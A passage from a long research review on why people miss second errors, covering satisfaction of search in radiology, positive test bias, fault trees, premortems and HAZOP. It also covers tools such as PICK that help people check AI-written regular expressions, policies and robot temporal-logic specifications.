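Nobody timed how long the participants in the robot experiments kept searching after they found a winning plan, so the idea that they stopped there is still a guess. Radiologists' searches are easier to study, because everything they have to search is on the screen and an eye tracker can record where they look. Radiologists also make a mistake that looks similar, becoming more likely to miss a second abnormality in an image after they find the first. Researchers in the 1960s thought radiologists stopped looking because the first find satisfied them, and named the effect "satisfaction of search".

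Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021) review the research since then in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*. They report that such misses can make up as much as a third of certain kinds of reading errors, and that about 30 years passed before anyone tested whether early stopping caused the misses.

### Adding a nodule to a chest X-ray

Berbaum, Franken and colleagues tested the effect in the laboratory in *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology* (1990). They took images with "native" abnormalities, meaning ones the patients really had, and made copies with a simulated nodule (a small round lump) added elsewhere. Readers saw both versions, and the researchers scored only what they reported about the native abnormalities. These looked the same in both versions, so any difference in detection had to come from the nodule. Accuracy fell significantly when the nodule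 was present.

A later reanalysis of film experiments from 1990 and 2000 indicates the size of the effect. When even their least confident reports were counted, readers reported about 60% of the native abnormalities without the nodule and 52% with it. Their false alarm rate for other abnormalities also fell, from 33% to 25%. The nodule had apparently made them less accurate and more reluctant to report anything else.

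*Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015* (Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues, 2015) reported the reanalysis alongside a new experiment. Twenty radiologists read 64 digital chest images, again with and without an added nodule. This time the nodule did not reduce accuracy or shorten the inspection, but it still made the radiologists more reluctant to report other abnormalities. The researchers do not know why the effect changed. Their result resembles the affirmation bias in the 2023 robot experiment more than early stopping, since the radiologists missed more abnormalities despite looking for just as long.

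### Did the readers stop looking?

Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1991) timed ten observers in *Time Course of Satisfaction of Search*. A typical inspection lasted 46 seconds, and the observers found the nodule after 18 seconds and the native abnormality after 25. On these averages, they kept inspecting the image for 28 seconds after finding the nodule. The nodule's presence did not change how long they took to find native abnormalities, and they spent the same total time on images with two abnormalities, one or none.

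Total time doesn't show how readers divide it, though. A reader who spends ten seconds examining and reporting a nodule, and still finishes in 46 seconds, has ten seconds less for the rest of the image. *Satisfaction of search from detection of pulmonary nodules in computed tomography of the chest* (Berbaum, Schartz and colleagues, 2013) reported something like this in 32 trainee radiologists reading CT scans. A CT scan consists of many slices, so the researchers could time parts of it separately. Readers spent about 9 seconds longer on the slices with an added nodule and about 12 seconds less on the others, with no significant change in the total. They missed more native abnormalities but also raised fewer false alarms, so here, too, they had become more reluctant to report.

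Eye movements show more directly whether a reader looked at the abnormality. Researchers distinguish three kinds of miss: the reader never looks at the abnormality, looks too briefly to recognise it, or looks long enough but dismisses it. Early stopping is most likely to produce the first kind.

In chest X-rays, most misses are of the other two kinds. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1998), in *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect*, tracked the gaze of 20 radiologists. The radiologists looked at native abnormalities for an average of 9.4 seconds when a nodule was present and they missed the abnormality, and for 9.5 seconds before reporting it when no nodule was present. Samuel and colleagues (1995), in *Mechanism of Satisfaction of Search*, also found that their eight radiologists had looked at most of the nodules they missed. In that study, obvious native abnormalities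 made subtle nodules harder to detect, but the nodules did not make native abnormalities harder to detect.

Studies of the abdomen gave a different result. Some patients receive a contrast material that makes the intestines stand out on the image, and radiologists then report fewer abnormalities elsewhere. *Cause of satisfaction of search effects in contrast studies of the abdomen* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 1996) found that ten radiologists spent significantly less time looking at the regions without contrast than at the same regions of a plain X-ray. Most of their misses on the contrast images happened because they didn't scan these regions properly. The experiment used cases that had shown especially large effects in an earlier one, so the result may not be typical. Even so, people can miss things because they don't search everywhere, without finishing any sooner.

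### Three explanations and a new name

Adamo and colleagues compare three explanations for the effect. The first is early stopping. The second is "perceptual set", in which finding one target biases people towards others like it. The third is "resource depletion", in which the first target takes up attention and memory that people need to recognise another.

Much of the newer evidence comes from psychologists, who reproduced the effect with students looking for Ts among L-like shapes. The students rarely stopped right after finding one T, but those who searched for less time after the first find missed more second targets, even after the researchers accounted for differences in how well they sustained attention. People who expected a second target searched longer.

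There is also good evidence for perceptual set. In a simulated baggage check with nearly 100 possible targets, people missed fewer second targets when these resembled the first, especially when the two were identical. They still missed some identical ones, so similarity can't fully explain the misses. Adamo, Roque and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers*, tested 34 people with experience of breast imaging and 42 students, with no time limit for each image. Participants found 52% of lesions that appeared alone but only 30% of second lesions, and experience made no difference to the size of this gap. The students found 37% of second lesions that matched the first and 19% of those that didn't, while the experienced group found about 30% of each.

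The main evidence for resource depletion comes from experiments that removed the first target from the display once a person had found it. People then missed fewer second targets, presumably because they no longer had to keep track of the first.

Adamo and colleagues combine these findings in their attentional template theory, which is largely untested. A person who finds a target holds it in working memory as a template for the rest of the search. The template draws attention to similar items and leaves less capacity for recognising others, but it fades with time. On this theory, people who search for longer do better partly because the template has faded, so a link between short searches and misses does not prove that people stopped too soon.

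Because the effect has so many possible causes, psychologists began to call it "subsequent search misses", which describes the error without explaining it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* goes further and treats early stopping as a mistaken idea that remains only in the old name. The term "satisficing" could mislead people in the same way, because it attributes wrong approvals of specifications to a cause that nobody has yet observed.

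### Ghosts in the forest

The newest direct test supports early stopping after all. In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests and jungles. Sixty people without medical training each had half an hour to search 60 scenes for up to two faces per scene. Some faces were easy to see and others blended into the background. As in the X-ray experiments, the hard face looked the same whether or not the scene also had an easy one.

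People found 58% of the hard faces that appeared alone and 48% of those that appeared with an easy face. To see whether people had stopped early, Hollingworth and colleagues measured search time, excluding the time spent reporting a face. People who missed a hard face that was alone searched for 16.5 seconds before giving up, compared with 12.8 seconds in total for those who found the easy face but missed the hard one.

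Such comparisons need care, because the face that people find second is usually the harder one for them to see. If researchers count only the scenes in which people found the easy face first, they drop those in which the hard face happened to stand out, and the hit rate falls even if finding one face has no effect on finding the other. The expected rate without any such effect is

pq / (pq + 1 − p),

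where p is the chance of finding the hard face when it is alone and q is the share of double finds in which the easy face came first. With p = 0.58 and q = 0.88, this gives about 55%. The actual rate was 46%, so about nine points of the apparent 12-point drop remain after the correction.

After finding an easy face, people kept searching for between 2.4 and 21.2 seconds. Those who searched longer found more of the hard faces in scenes with two faces (a correlation of 0.54), and the presence of an easy face reduced their success with hard faces by less (a correlation of −0.32). The second correlation is more informative, because people who search longer would probably find more faces under any conditions. But it accounts for only about a tenth of the variation between people.

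Eighteen radiologists at a conference did a shorter version of the experiment. They found 69% of the hard faces that appeared alone and 50% of those that appeared with an easy one, and they too stopped searching sooner after finding an easy face. The group was small, but it showed no sign of having learned to avoid the error through work in radiology.

Hollingworth and colleagues conclude that early stopping was a substantial cause of the misses and that other causes may have contributed, which seems fair. People took less than eight seconds on average to find a hard face that was alone. When they missed one beside an easy face, they had searched for 13 seconds, so the extra four seconds would probably have helped with only some of the missed faces.

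Stopping sooner was also partly reasonable. Only a third of the scenes with an easy face had a second face, while half of the scenes without an easy face had a hard one. Participants therefore had less reason to continue after finding an easy face than after finding nothing. They didn't know these proportions, but they could have formed a rough impression of them as they searched.

### Finding a fault and finding a success

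Radiologists search less well after finding a fault, whereas plan checkers are thought to do so after finding a success. The difference matters because a checker who finds one losing plan can answer "invalid" and stop, but a radiologist who finds a fracture still has to look for a tumour. Approving a specification after finding one winning plan is like declaring a patient healthy after looking at one healthy lung.

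The radiology results apply more directly to someone repairing a specification than to someone who only has to approve or reject. An engineer who finds one losing plan and adds a rule to prevent it may overlook a second, unrelated gap in the rules. When the task is only to approve or reject, the results are more useful as a guide to studying early stopping than as evidence of whether it happens.

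Finding a winning plan could still disturb a checker's search in all three of the ways that Adamo and colleagues discuss. The checker may stop, may think only of similar plans, or may be too busy remembering that plan to work out another. Longer searches would mainly help with stopping too early.

### How to test for early stopping in plan checking

An experimenter could adapt the added-nodule method by adding a winning plan that is easy to find. Suppose two maps differ by a single wall. Without the wall, an open corridor gives the robot an obvious safe route to its goal. With the wall, the corridor is blocked and the only safe route is long and winding. The same specification applies to both maps and permits the same losing route past a hazard. If people stop at the first winning plan they find, they should wrongly approve the specification more often when the corridor is open.

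Participants could trace each plan on the map as they think of it, while software records the order and time of each plan. The time from finishing the first winning plan to answering, minus any tracing time, would correspond to the search time after the first face. An eye tracker could record whether participants looked at the hazard. The main explanations for wrong approvals predict different results.

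| Reason for approving | Search after first winning plan | Plans traced | Gaze on the hazard | Effect of opening the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at the first winning plan | Short | Usually one | Little | More wrong approvals |
| Approves by default | Often no winning plan to time from | Few or none | Little | Little |
| Thinks the rules are stricter than they are | Can be long | Can be several | Can be long | Little |
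| Takes "always wins" to mean "can win" | Short | Usually one | Little | Small |

People who stop early and people who misunderstand "always" would have similar results on these measures, so the experimenter might still have to show both groups a losing plan to tell them apart.

Gaze is harder to interpret in plan checking than in radiology, because an abnormality is in the image but the checker has to imagine a losing plan. A person can stare at a hazard without asking whether the rules let the robot reach it. Some failures, such as arriving late, don't correspond to any location on the map. For those, it would be more useful to record whether the checker went back to the rule that sets the deadline.

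Measuring a search may also change it. In the 1991 experiment, interrupting readers to time their finds made them less accurate. In *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 2000), radiologists described aloud what they were attending to, and Adamo and colleagues report that this reduced the misses the study was meant to examine. Some participants should therefore check specifications without tracing plans or talking, to show whether their accuracy differs.

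Timing alone would show only that people who search for less time make more mistakes. The experimenter could test whether the short search causes the mistakes by disabling the answer buttons of a randomly chosen half of the participants for a minute after their first winning plan. If these participants then catch more losing plans than the others, early stopping was reducing their accuracy. They might instead spend the minute tracing the same corridor again, which would mean they need something other than more time.

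## Asking people to look for ways a plan can fail

Extra time may only produce more plans that work, so asking people to look for failures might help more. Researchers have tried this in several forms, but few of their participants were checking robots. Most were solving puzzles or reviewing software, project plans or hospital procedures.

### What software testers do unprompted

In functional testing, a tester reads a description of what a program should do, chooses some inputs and checks the results, without studying the code. Suppose a program should accept the number of a month, from 1 to 12. In a positive test, the tester enters 7 and checks that the program accepts it. In a negative test, the tester enters 0, 13 or "July" and checks that the program rejects it.

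*Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994) reports two experiments on functional testing with people of varying expertise. They found substantial evidence that people preferred positive tests, which are meant to show the program working. Even equal numbers of positive and negative tests would not be balanced. A program that takes the number of a month, for example, has one kind of valid input but at least three kinds of invalid input (too low, too high and not a number), so an even split would test each invalid kind less than the valid one.

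In *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing* (1994), Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman listened to testers who talked as they worked, and concluded that testers get their ideas about what to try from the program's specification. They therefore recommend complete and thorough specifications. This is good advice when the specification is the standard for judging a program, but it is less helpful to someone checking the specification itself, because the most dangerous failures may involve things missing from it.

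### The 2-4-6 task

Psychologists have mostly studied positive testing with a puzzle that Peter Wason published in 1960. The experimenter has in mind a rule about sets of three numbers and tells participants that 2-4-6 fits it. Participants try to work out the rule by proposing other sets and learning whether each one fits. Many guess "numbers that increase by 2" and try 6-8-10 or 20-22-24. They grow confident because each set fits. But the rule is "increasing numbers", so every set that fits their guess also fits the rule. They can discover that they are wrong only by trying a set that breaks their guess, such as 2-4-7.

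Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, showed that whether people should test the cases they expect to fail depends on how their guess relates to the truth. Wason deliberately chose a rule broader than the likely guesses. If the rule had been "consecutive even numbers", then 1-3-5, a positive test of "increasing by 2", would have refuted the guess, and no negative test could have.

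Klayman and Ha also showed that positive tests are often the efficient choice. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have a disease, and a doctor picks out 100 people as having it and is right about 70. Then 30 of the 100 people the doctor picked don't have the disease, and 30 of the other 900 do. A positive test, which checks someone the doctor picked, has a 30% chance of exposing an error, compared with 3.3% for a negative test, which checks someone the doctor didn't pick. More generally, if a share *t* of cases has the property and the hypothesis covers the same share, a positive test is (1 − *t*)/*t* times as likely to expose an error as a negative one. Here *t* is 0.1 and the ratio is 9.

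The advantage of positive tests disappears when the property is common, and it may disappear when the hypothesis picks out far too few or too many cases. Positive tests can't reveal that a hypothesis is too narrow, as in Wason's task, because every case it picks out has the property.

Telling people to try to refute their guesses has had mixed results. Tweney and colleagues (1980), in *Strategies of Rule Discovery in an Inference Task*, found that this instruction changed which sets of numbers people proposed but did not help them find the rule. Other researchers have had more success with it. Tweney's team got a large improvement by changing the labels. Participants learned that every set was either "DAX" or "MED". The DAX sets were increasing numbers, and the MED sets were everything else. According to Klayman and Ha, participants ran even fewer negative tests than usual, but they treated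 DAX and MED as two rules to discover and ran positive tests of both.

This suggests that people may check specifications better when they are given a second thing to look for, such as "plans in which the robot gets caught", than when they are asked to doubt that the robot always wins. The participant in the 2024 experiment who imagined a robot trying to lose did something similar.

### Where to start looking for a losing plan

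Participants in Wason's puzzle needed a rule that covered all the right sets and no others, but a specification is valid as long as every plan it permits wins, even if it forbids some plans that would have won. A checker therefore learns nothing about validity from a forbidden plan, and is right to concentrate on permitted ones. The mistake is to choose permitted plans that are likely to win, when the checker should be looking for those most likely to fail. Klayman and Ha make the same distinction between testing cases that don't fit a hypothesis and testing the cases most likely to prove it wrong.

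A checker can look for a losing plan from either end, by taking a plan the rules permit and asking whether it violates the intent, or by taking a plan that violates the intent and asking whether the rules permit it. Let P again be the set of permitted plans, and V the set of all plans that violate the intent, whether or not the rules permit them. The losing plans are those in both sets. If the checker draws a plan at random, the chances of finding one are

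|P ∩ V| / |P| when starting from permitted plans, and

|P ∩ V| / |V| when starting from violations.

The numerators are the same, so starting from the smaller set is better. On the 6 by 6 grid, that meant starting from the hazard, because only one of the 252 routes entered it.

V is usually much larger than this, because a robot can also fail by wandering aimlessly or doing nothing, and the rules forbid most such behaviour. The checker can still manage the search by taking one kind of failure at a time, such as entering the hazard or arriving late. That requires a list of the kinds of failure, and people are poor at noticing what a list leaves out.

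### When whole branches are missing

A fault tree is a diagram that starts with a failure and divides its possible causes into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) gave students a tree of reasons a car won't start. It had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and mischief, plus one for "all other problems". The students estimated what share of starting failures belonged to each branch.

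Other students saw a tree with three branches removed. They should have moved the missing causes into "all other problems", but moved few of them.

| Branches removed | "Other" with the full tree | "Other" after removal | Correct transfer | Missing causes ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting system, ignition, mischief | 8% | 14% | 47% | 13% |
| Battery, fuel, engine | 8% | 23% | 61% | 17% |

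The "correct transfer" column adds the full-tree estimates for the missing branches to the estimate for "other". The last column shows what would happen if students forgot the missing causes and divided all the failures among the branches they could see, in the same proportions as before. The students' answers were much closer to the figures in the last column than to the correct ones. Experienced mechanics did better, but they too raised "all other problems" by only about half as much as they should have.

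Fischhoff and colleagues also found that splitting one branch into two made people judge it more important, while adding detail to the tree had only small effects.

Researchers later disagreed about why people underestimate the "other" branch. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tried to separate three explanations. People may be unable to think of the missing causes (availability). They may think of them but file them under a remaining branch (ambiguity), for example by counting a corroded ignition cable as a battery problem. Or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility). Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the story behind the tree was and had people list causes as a separate task.

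The dispute matters to anyone designing a check. If people can't think of what is missing, they need prompts or examples. If they trust the list too much, a warning that it is incomplete might be enough. If they are only filing causes under different headings, the estimates of how much they overlook are too high.

A specification is also a list of things somebody thought of. A checker who sees rules about walls, battery charge and deadlines may assume they cover everything important, as the students did with the tree. However, the students were estimating how common various causes were, which is a different task from searching for one failure.

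### Imagining that the plan has already failed

*Back to the Future* (Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, 1989) studied "prospective hindsight", which means imagining that a future event has already happened and then explaining it. Gary Klein, who had led the research on fire commanders, built a planning exercise called a premortem around the idea and described it in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). The leader briefs a team on a plan and then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. For a few minutes, everyone privately writes down every reason they can think of for the failure. They then take turns reading out one reason each until they have shared them all, and the project manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

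Collins reports in *The premortem* that, in an experiment by Mitchell's team, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons than people who considered that it might happen. The team did not assess the quality of the reasons, so Klein misreports the experiment when writing that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Many later descriptions of the premortem repeat this figure.

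Listing 30% more reasons may raise the chance of catching a real problem by less than 30%, even if the extra reasons are as good as the others. Suppose each reason independently has a 10% chance of being a problem that will occur. A list of ten reasons then has a 65% chance of including at least one such problem, and a list of thirteen has a 75% chance. The gain is even smaller if people write down the most likely problems first.

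In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) compared the premortem with other ways of criticising a plan. They had 178 university students, each in one of five conditions, assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Collins reports that the premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

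Less confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with. These results don't show whether the students found the plan's real flaws. In the robot experiments, people were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, so an exercise that made everyone more doubtful could lead them to reject valid specifications as well as invalid ones.

Later experiments have the same limitation. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, asked 53 students about a plan for changing their passwords after a possible security breach. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered confidence more than imagining that it had succeeded or doing an unrelated task. In a second experiment with 43 students, those who discussed their reasons in groups did not lose significantly more confidence than those who worked alone.

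Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, tested premortems on a total of 2,345 people across three studies and a pilot. Participants predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems made them less confident, but also led them to blame their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as weather or bad luck. Premortems did not make them more likely to do anything to improve their results.

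Someone checking a specification could make a similar mistake. If they're told that a delivery robot has failed, they might suggest that a wheel fell off or that somebody locked the kitchen. Those are real risks, but they don't reveal a gap in the rules. It would be better to tell them that the robot obeyed every rule and still failed, and then ask what it did.

### Did anyone catch real failures?

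Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) came closer to measuring this in *How to Catch a Black Swan*. They assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. The teams had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously used only a contact fuse. The researchers based the scenario on a historical case, so they knew some of the serious problems the original planners had missed.

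A panel of senior academics scored the results. According to Collins, the premortem teams found significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible, proposed better changes to the plan, and were better at finding the problems from the historical case. This is much better evidence that the method works than a drop in confidence. But 101 people make only about 20 teams, and one scenario can't show how well the method works on other plans.

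*Premortem light* tested a shorter version of the premortem with teams that had to carry out their plans. Each team used it for half of a series of challenges and its usual way of evaluating plans for the other half. When teams used the premortem, they made better plans, fixated on one approach less often and made significantly fewer errors, without taking longer overall.

Part of the benefit of a premortem may come from getting people to say what they already know. Klein describes a military software project in which a team member who had been silent at an earlier meeting pointed out during the premortem that an algorithm would run too slowly on some laptops in the field. The developers had already created a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it. This part of the benefit wouldn't apply to a person checking a specification alone, who has nobody to offend and may not know of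 any failure.

### Guide words

A premortem leaves people to think of the failures themselves. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, gives them more structure. A team examines a design part by part, states what each part should do, and uses a fixed set of guide words to suggest ways it might deviate from that. If a pipe should carry ten litres of coolant a minute, "no" suggests a blockage, "less" a leak and "reverse" a backward flow. For each deviation, the team asks what could cause it, how much harm it would do and whether the existing safeguards are enough.

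A chemical plant deviates from its design when something breaks or somebody makes a mistake, but someone checking a specification wants to know what can happen when the robot obeys every rule. For each deviation, the checker should therefore ask whether the rules permit it and whether it violates the intent.

Suppose the only rule is F[0,10](robot in the kitchen), with time in minutes. The user wants the robot to take a parcel to the kitchen within ten minutes, leave it there and keep out of the way. The checker writes out this intent, applies each guide word to the place, time, load and route, and compares the resulting behaviour with the rule.

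| Guide word | What the robot does | Does the rule permit it? |
|---|---|---|
| No | Stays where it is, outside the kitchen | No |
| Late | First reaches the kitchen at minute 12 | No |
| Other than | Goes to the laundry instead | No |
| Part of | Reaches the kitchen without the parcel | Yes |
| Less | Enters the kitchen for one second, too briefly to unload | Yes |
| More | Delivers the parcel, then stays and blocks the door | Yes |
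| As well as | Delivers the parcel, but goes through a sterile room on the way | Yes |
| Reverse | Reaches the kitchen with the parcel, then carries it away again | Yes |

All eight behaviours violate the intent, and the rule permits five of them, so the specification is invalid. An engineer could repair it by adding a rule for each of the five and then going through the guide words again. The engineer must also check that some plan still satisfies all the rules.

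The guide words make the checker start from failures and make it harder to stop after finding one sensible route. But the checker still needs to know the relevant facts. For example, "as well as" prompts the checker to consider the sterile room only if they know there is one.

### Two teams, one clinic

In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (2014), Potts, Anderson and colleagues tested two methods related to HAZOP at a London service for patients taking the blood-thinning drug warfarin. Two teams of five, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, worked from the same diagram of the service's tasks.

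One team spent two hours on the Structured What If Technique (SWIFT), which uses guide words and prompts. At each step, the facilitators asked questions such as "What if the patient list was not obtained?" and then asked about the effects. The other team spent six hours, including lunch, on a healthcare version of failure modes and effects analysis (HFMEA). They worked out how each step could fail and why, then rated how likely and how serious each failure was.

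The SWIFT team found 61 risks and the HFMEA team found 72. Only 17 of the SWIFT team's risks fully matched risks on the HFMEA team's list, and 11 partly matched. Of the 12 risks that the HFMEA team rated most serious and worth pursuing, the SWIFT team fully identified none and partly identified five.

Potts and colleagues used the overlap between the two teams' lists to estimate how many risks there were in total, much as ecologists estimate an animal population by comparing two rounds of trapping. Counting partial matches as half, the SWIFT team found 32% of the risks on the HFMEA list. If it also found 32% of all risks, its list of 61 means there were about 190 in total. Together the two teams found about 110 of these, or a little under 60%.

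The true total is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the more obvious risks, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. The estimate also leaves out risks that neither team was in a position to consider. Earlier investigations had identified poor communication with family doctors and other services as a major problem, but it hardly appeared on either list. Neither team mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles. The HFMEA team discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but set this aside because it didn't fit the procedure.

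The shared diagram covered only tasks under the service's direct control, which helps explain some of these omissions. Like the students with the incomplete fault tree, the teams worked within the categories they had. Someone who applies guide words only to the rules in a specification may likewise consider only what those rules cover, so it is probably better to apply them to a separate description of what the user wants and where the robot will work.

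The small overlap is a more encouraging sign for using second checkers, because the second team added dozens of risks. However, some of the difference between the teams may have come from their methods and the time they were allowed rather than from the people.

### Prompts for AI plans

Structured failure checks can help an AI system that writes plans. *SIMMER* (2026) tested a prompt that has a language model work through such checks before it produces a plan. Across 100 tasks, GPT-5.4's plans had an average of 1.48 fewer failures with the prompt. Irreversible failures fell by about a third, a drop of 0.18 per plan from 0.55. However, the model was improving its own plan, while people who review a plan have to notice someone else's mistakes.

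Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested prompts on 214 participants, who reviewed AI-generated plans for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article, along with the drafts that followed from the plans. The researchers had put an incorrect step in one plan, left a step out of another and added irrelevant steps to a third. They then checked the participants' written feedback for signs that the participants had noticed these errors.

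A control group of 60 people only pressed a button to proceed. A "what if" group of 50 chose the most critical step in each plan and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. An "assumptions" group of 45 chose at least one step and identified what the AI had assumed. The remaining 59 did both exercises.

The "what if" group accepted faulty work most often and the assumptions group least often. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the control group, so asking people to imagine a failure had no clear benefit or harm.

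A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict this. It gave the assumptions group the lowest accuracy, with less than half the control group's odds of a correct judgment. But it also reversed the order of all four groups and rated the faulty plans as easier to judge than the sound ones, the opposite of the raw scores. This would make sense if the analysis had accidentally predicted wrong answers instead of right ones, in which case it would support the original result. Until the researchers clarify this, the advantage of the assumptions prompt is uncertain.

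The "what if" prompt was also poorly suited to the errors. Asking what happens if a step fails takes for granted that the step belongs in the plan, so the question doesn't naturally lead people to incorrect or irrelevant steps. They also can't select a step that is missing. A person checking a robot's rules would have the same trouble if asked what happens when the robot breaks a rule, because the failures that matter occur while the robot is following all of its rules.

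The "what if" questions came from a template, whereas GPT-4o wrote possible assumptions for each step of each plan, and participants could choose from these or enter their own. The assumptions group may have done better because it had something specific to disagree with.

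## Software that shows the checker a revealing example

Software can also find a plan that the rules permit and show it to the checker, who decides whether they would be happy with it. The checker still has to judge individual plans but no longer has to think of them.

If someone has written the whole intent as a formula, software can even do the judging. A model checker is a program that searches a system's possible behaviours for one that breaks a formula. To check a specification φ against a formalised intent ψ, it searches for a plan that satisfies

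φ ∧ ¬ψ,

which is a plan that obeys the rules but violates the intent. Suppose that, on the 6 by 6 grid, φ requires the robot to reach the goal within ten moves and ψ also requires it to stay out of the bottom-right cell. Only one of the 252 paths satisfies φ ∧ ¬ψ, and a model checker will find it. But an engineer who had thought of writing ψ would have put the rule about the hazard into the specification in the first place.

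Software can help even when nobody has written down what the user wants. It can compare two specifications and find a plan that one permits and the other forbids. The user's verdict on that plan is then evidence against one of them. On the grid, φ and ψ disagree about only one path. A few random paths would almost certainly not include it, but a program that searches for a disagreement can only show that path.

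### Choosing between candidates

Prasad, Austen and colleagues built PICK, a tool based on this idea, and describe it in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (2026). They are in Shriram Krishnamurthi's group at Brown University, which also worked on the studies of misconceptions about linear temporal logic (LTL). The main version of PICK handles regular expressions, which are patterns that define a set of strings, such as all valid dates. A regular expression permits some strings and excludes the rest, just as a specification permits some plans and excludes the rest.

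Developers often ask a language model to write one, and the answer can be hard to check. When the researchers asked GPT-5 for an expression that accepts only valid dates, it produced five dense lines of symbols. PICK asks for several answers and works as follows:

1. The user describes the strings they want in English, and a language model writes about four candidate expressions.
2. PICK groups together any candidates that match exactly the same strings.
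3. It computes strings that some candidates match and others don't, and shows the user two of them.
4. The user accepts or rejects each string, or marks it "unsure", which has no effect on the scores.
5. When the user accepts a string, each candidate that matches it gets an upvote and every other candidate gets a downvote. When the user rejects a string, each candidate that matches it gets a downvote, and the others get nothing.
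6. Two downvotes eliminate a candidate. PICK repeats the process until it has one candidate with at least one upvote, or none at all.

A rejected string earns nobody an upvote because a candidate could otherwise win merely because the user disliked everything else.

In the researchers' sample run, the user wants Unix file paths, strings that give a file's location. The table shows each candidate's upvotes and downvotes after each answer.

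| String | Answer | Candidates that match | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| /a/a | accept | R1, R4 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| ../a/ | accept | R2, R4 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 2, out | 2 / 0 |
| /a | accept | R1, R4 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 2, out | out | 3 / 0 |
| // | reject | R1 | 2 / 2, out | out | out | 3 / 0 |

Four answers are enough to leave only R4, and the user never has to read an expression. If PICK eliminates every candidate, either the language model didn't write a correct one or the user gave inconsistent answers. The user can then change the description, and PICK applies the earlier answers to the new candidates.

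The same procedure works for any formal language in which software can compute the cases that fit A but not B. Prasad and colleagues also built versions for LTL and for access-control policies, which are rules about who may do what with which file.

### How well people did with PICK

Prasad and colleagues ran separate studies on regular expressions and access-control policies, each with 150 crowd workers who had some programming experience. In each study, a third of the workers chose from a list of candidates without further help, a third used PICK with the candidates visible, and a third used PICK with the candidates hidden. The table gives the share of correct answers.

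| Task | Chose from a list | PICK, candidates visible | PICK, candidates hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings with "b" in every even position | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Dates (no correct candidate) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Accounting policy | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Grading policy | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Technology policy | 46% | 60% | 64% |

On five of the seven tasks, at least one PICK group did significantly better than the people with only a list. Seeing the candidates made no significant difference. Practice with regular expressions did little to prevent mistakes. In the list group, 13 people said they used them regularly, and none got both the first task and the dates right.

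The result for dates is hard to interpret because the right outcome was to eliminate all four candidates, and a careless user who misjudged a few strings would often have done so too. In the study of policies, PICK users were between two and four times as likely as the list group to reject every candidate, even though one was correct. The researchers noticed this afterwards and didn't test it statistically. Wrongly rejecting every policy is still safer than choosing a slightly faulty one, because a user left with no policy knows that something is wrong, while a faulty policy may go unnoticed until the wrong person opens a file.

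Prasad and colleagues don't report how long people took, since crowd workers may do other things at the same time. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from people spending longer on the task.

In a third study, 50 crowd workers who weren't assumed to know any LTL used PICK on three sentences about coloured lights. The candidates were formulas that people trained in LTL had written for the same sentences in the earlier studies. The crowd workers ended with the correct formula 56% of the time, compared with 43% and 44% for the trained people in two of those studies. The comparison is biased towards PICK, because its candidates always included a correct formula, while the trained people had to write their own.

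Most of the difference came from the sentence "Red is on in exactly one state". Some experts had written a formula for it that also permits a light that comes on twice. PICK can show people such a light, so the result is further evidence that people make errors because they don't consider other plans.

PICK also gives users little chance to stop early, because it keeps supplying new cases until it has dealt with the candidates. Its users still got between 16% and 42% of the answers in the table wrong, and most of those errors must have come from misjudging individual cases.

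### Examples for robots

Danas, Nelson and colleagues had already proposed something similar for robots in *Formal Dialogue Model for Language Grounding Error Recovery* (2019). A neural network translated spoken-style commands into LTL and got about 80% of new commands right, but its ten most likely translations included the right one 98% to 99% of the time. The researchers therefore wanted the robot to show the user plans that fit one translation and not the others, a technique called semantic differencing.

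One command was "avoid room 1 until you go to landmark 1". The correct translation was (¬room 1) U landmark 1, and a wrong one was (¬landmark 1) U room 1. On the map, landmark 1 was inside room 1, so every plan that satisfied the correct formula also satisfied the wrong one. The formulas differed only on plans where the robot enters the room somewhere other than the landmark, so the software should show the user one of those plans.

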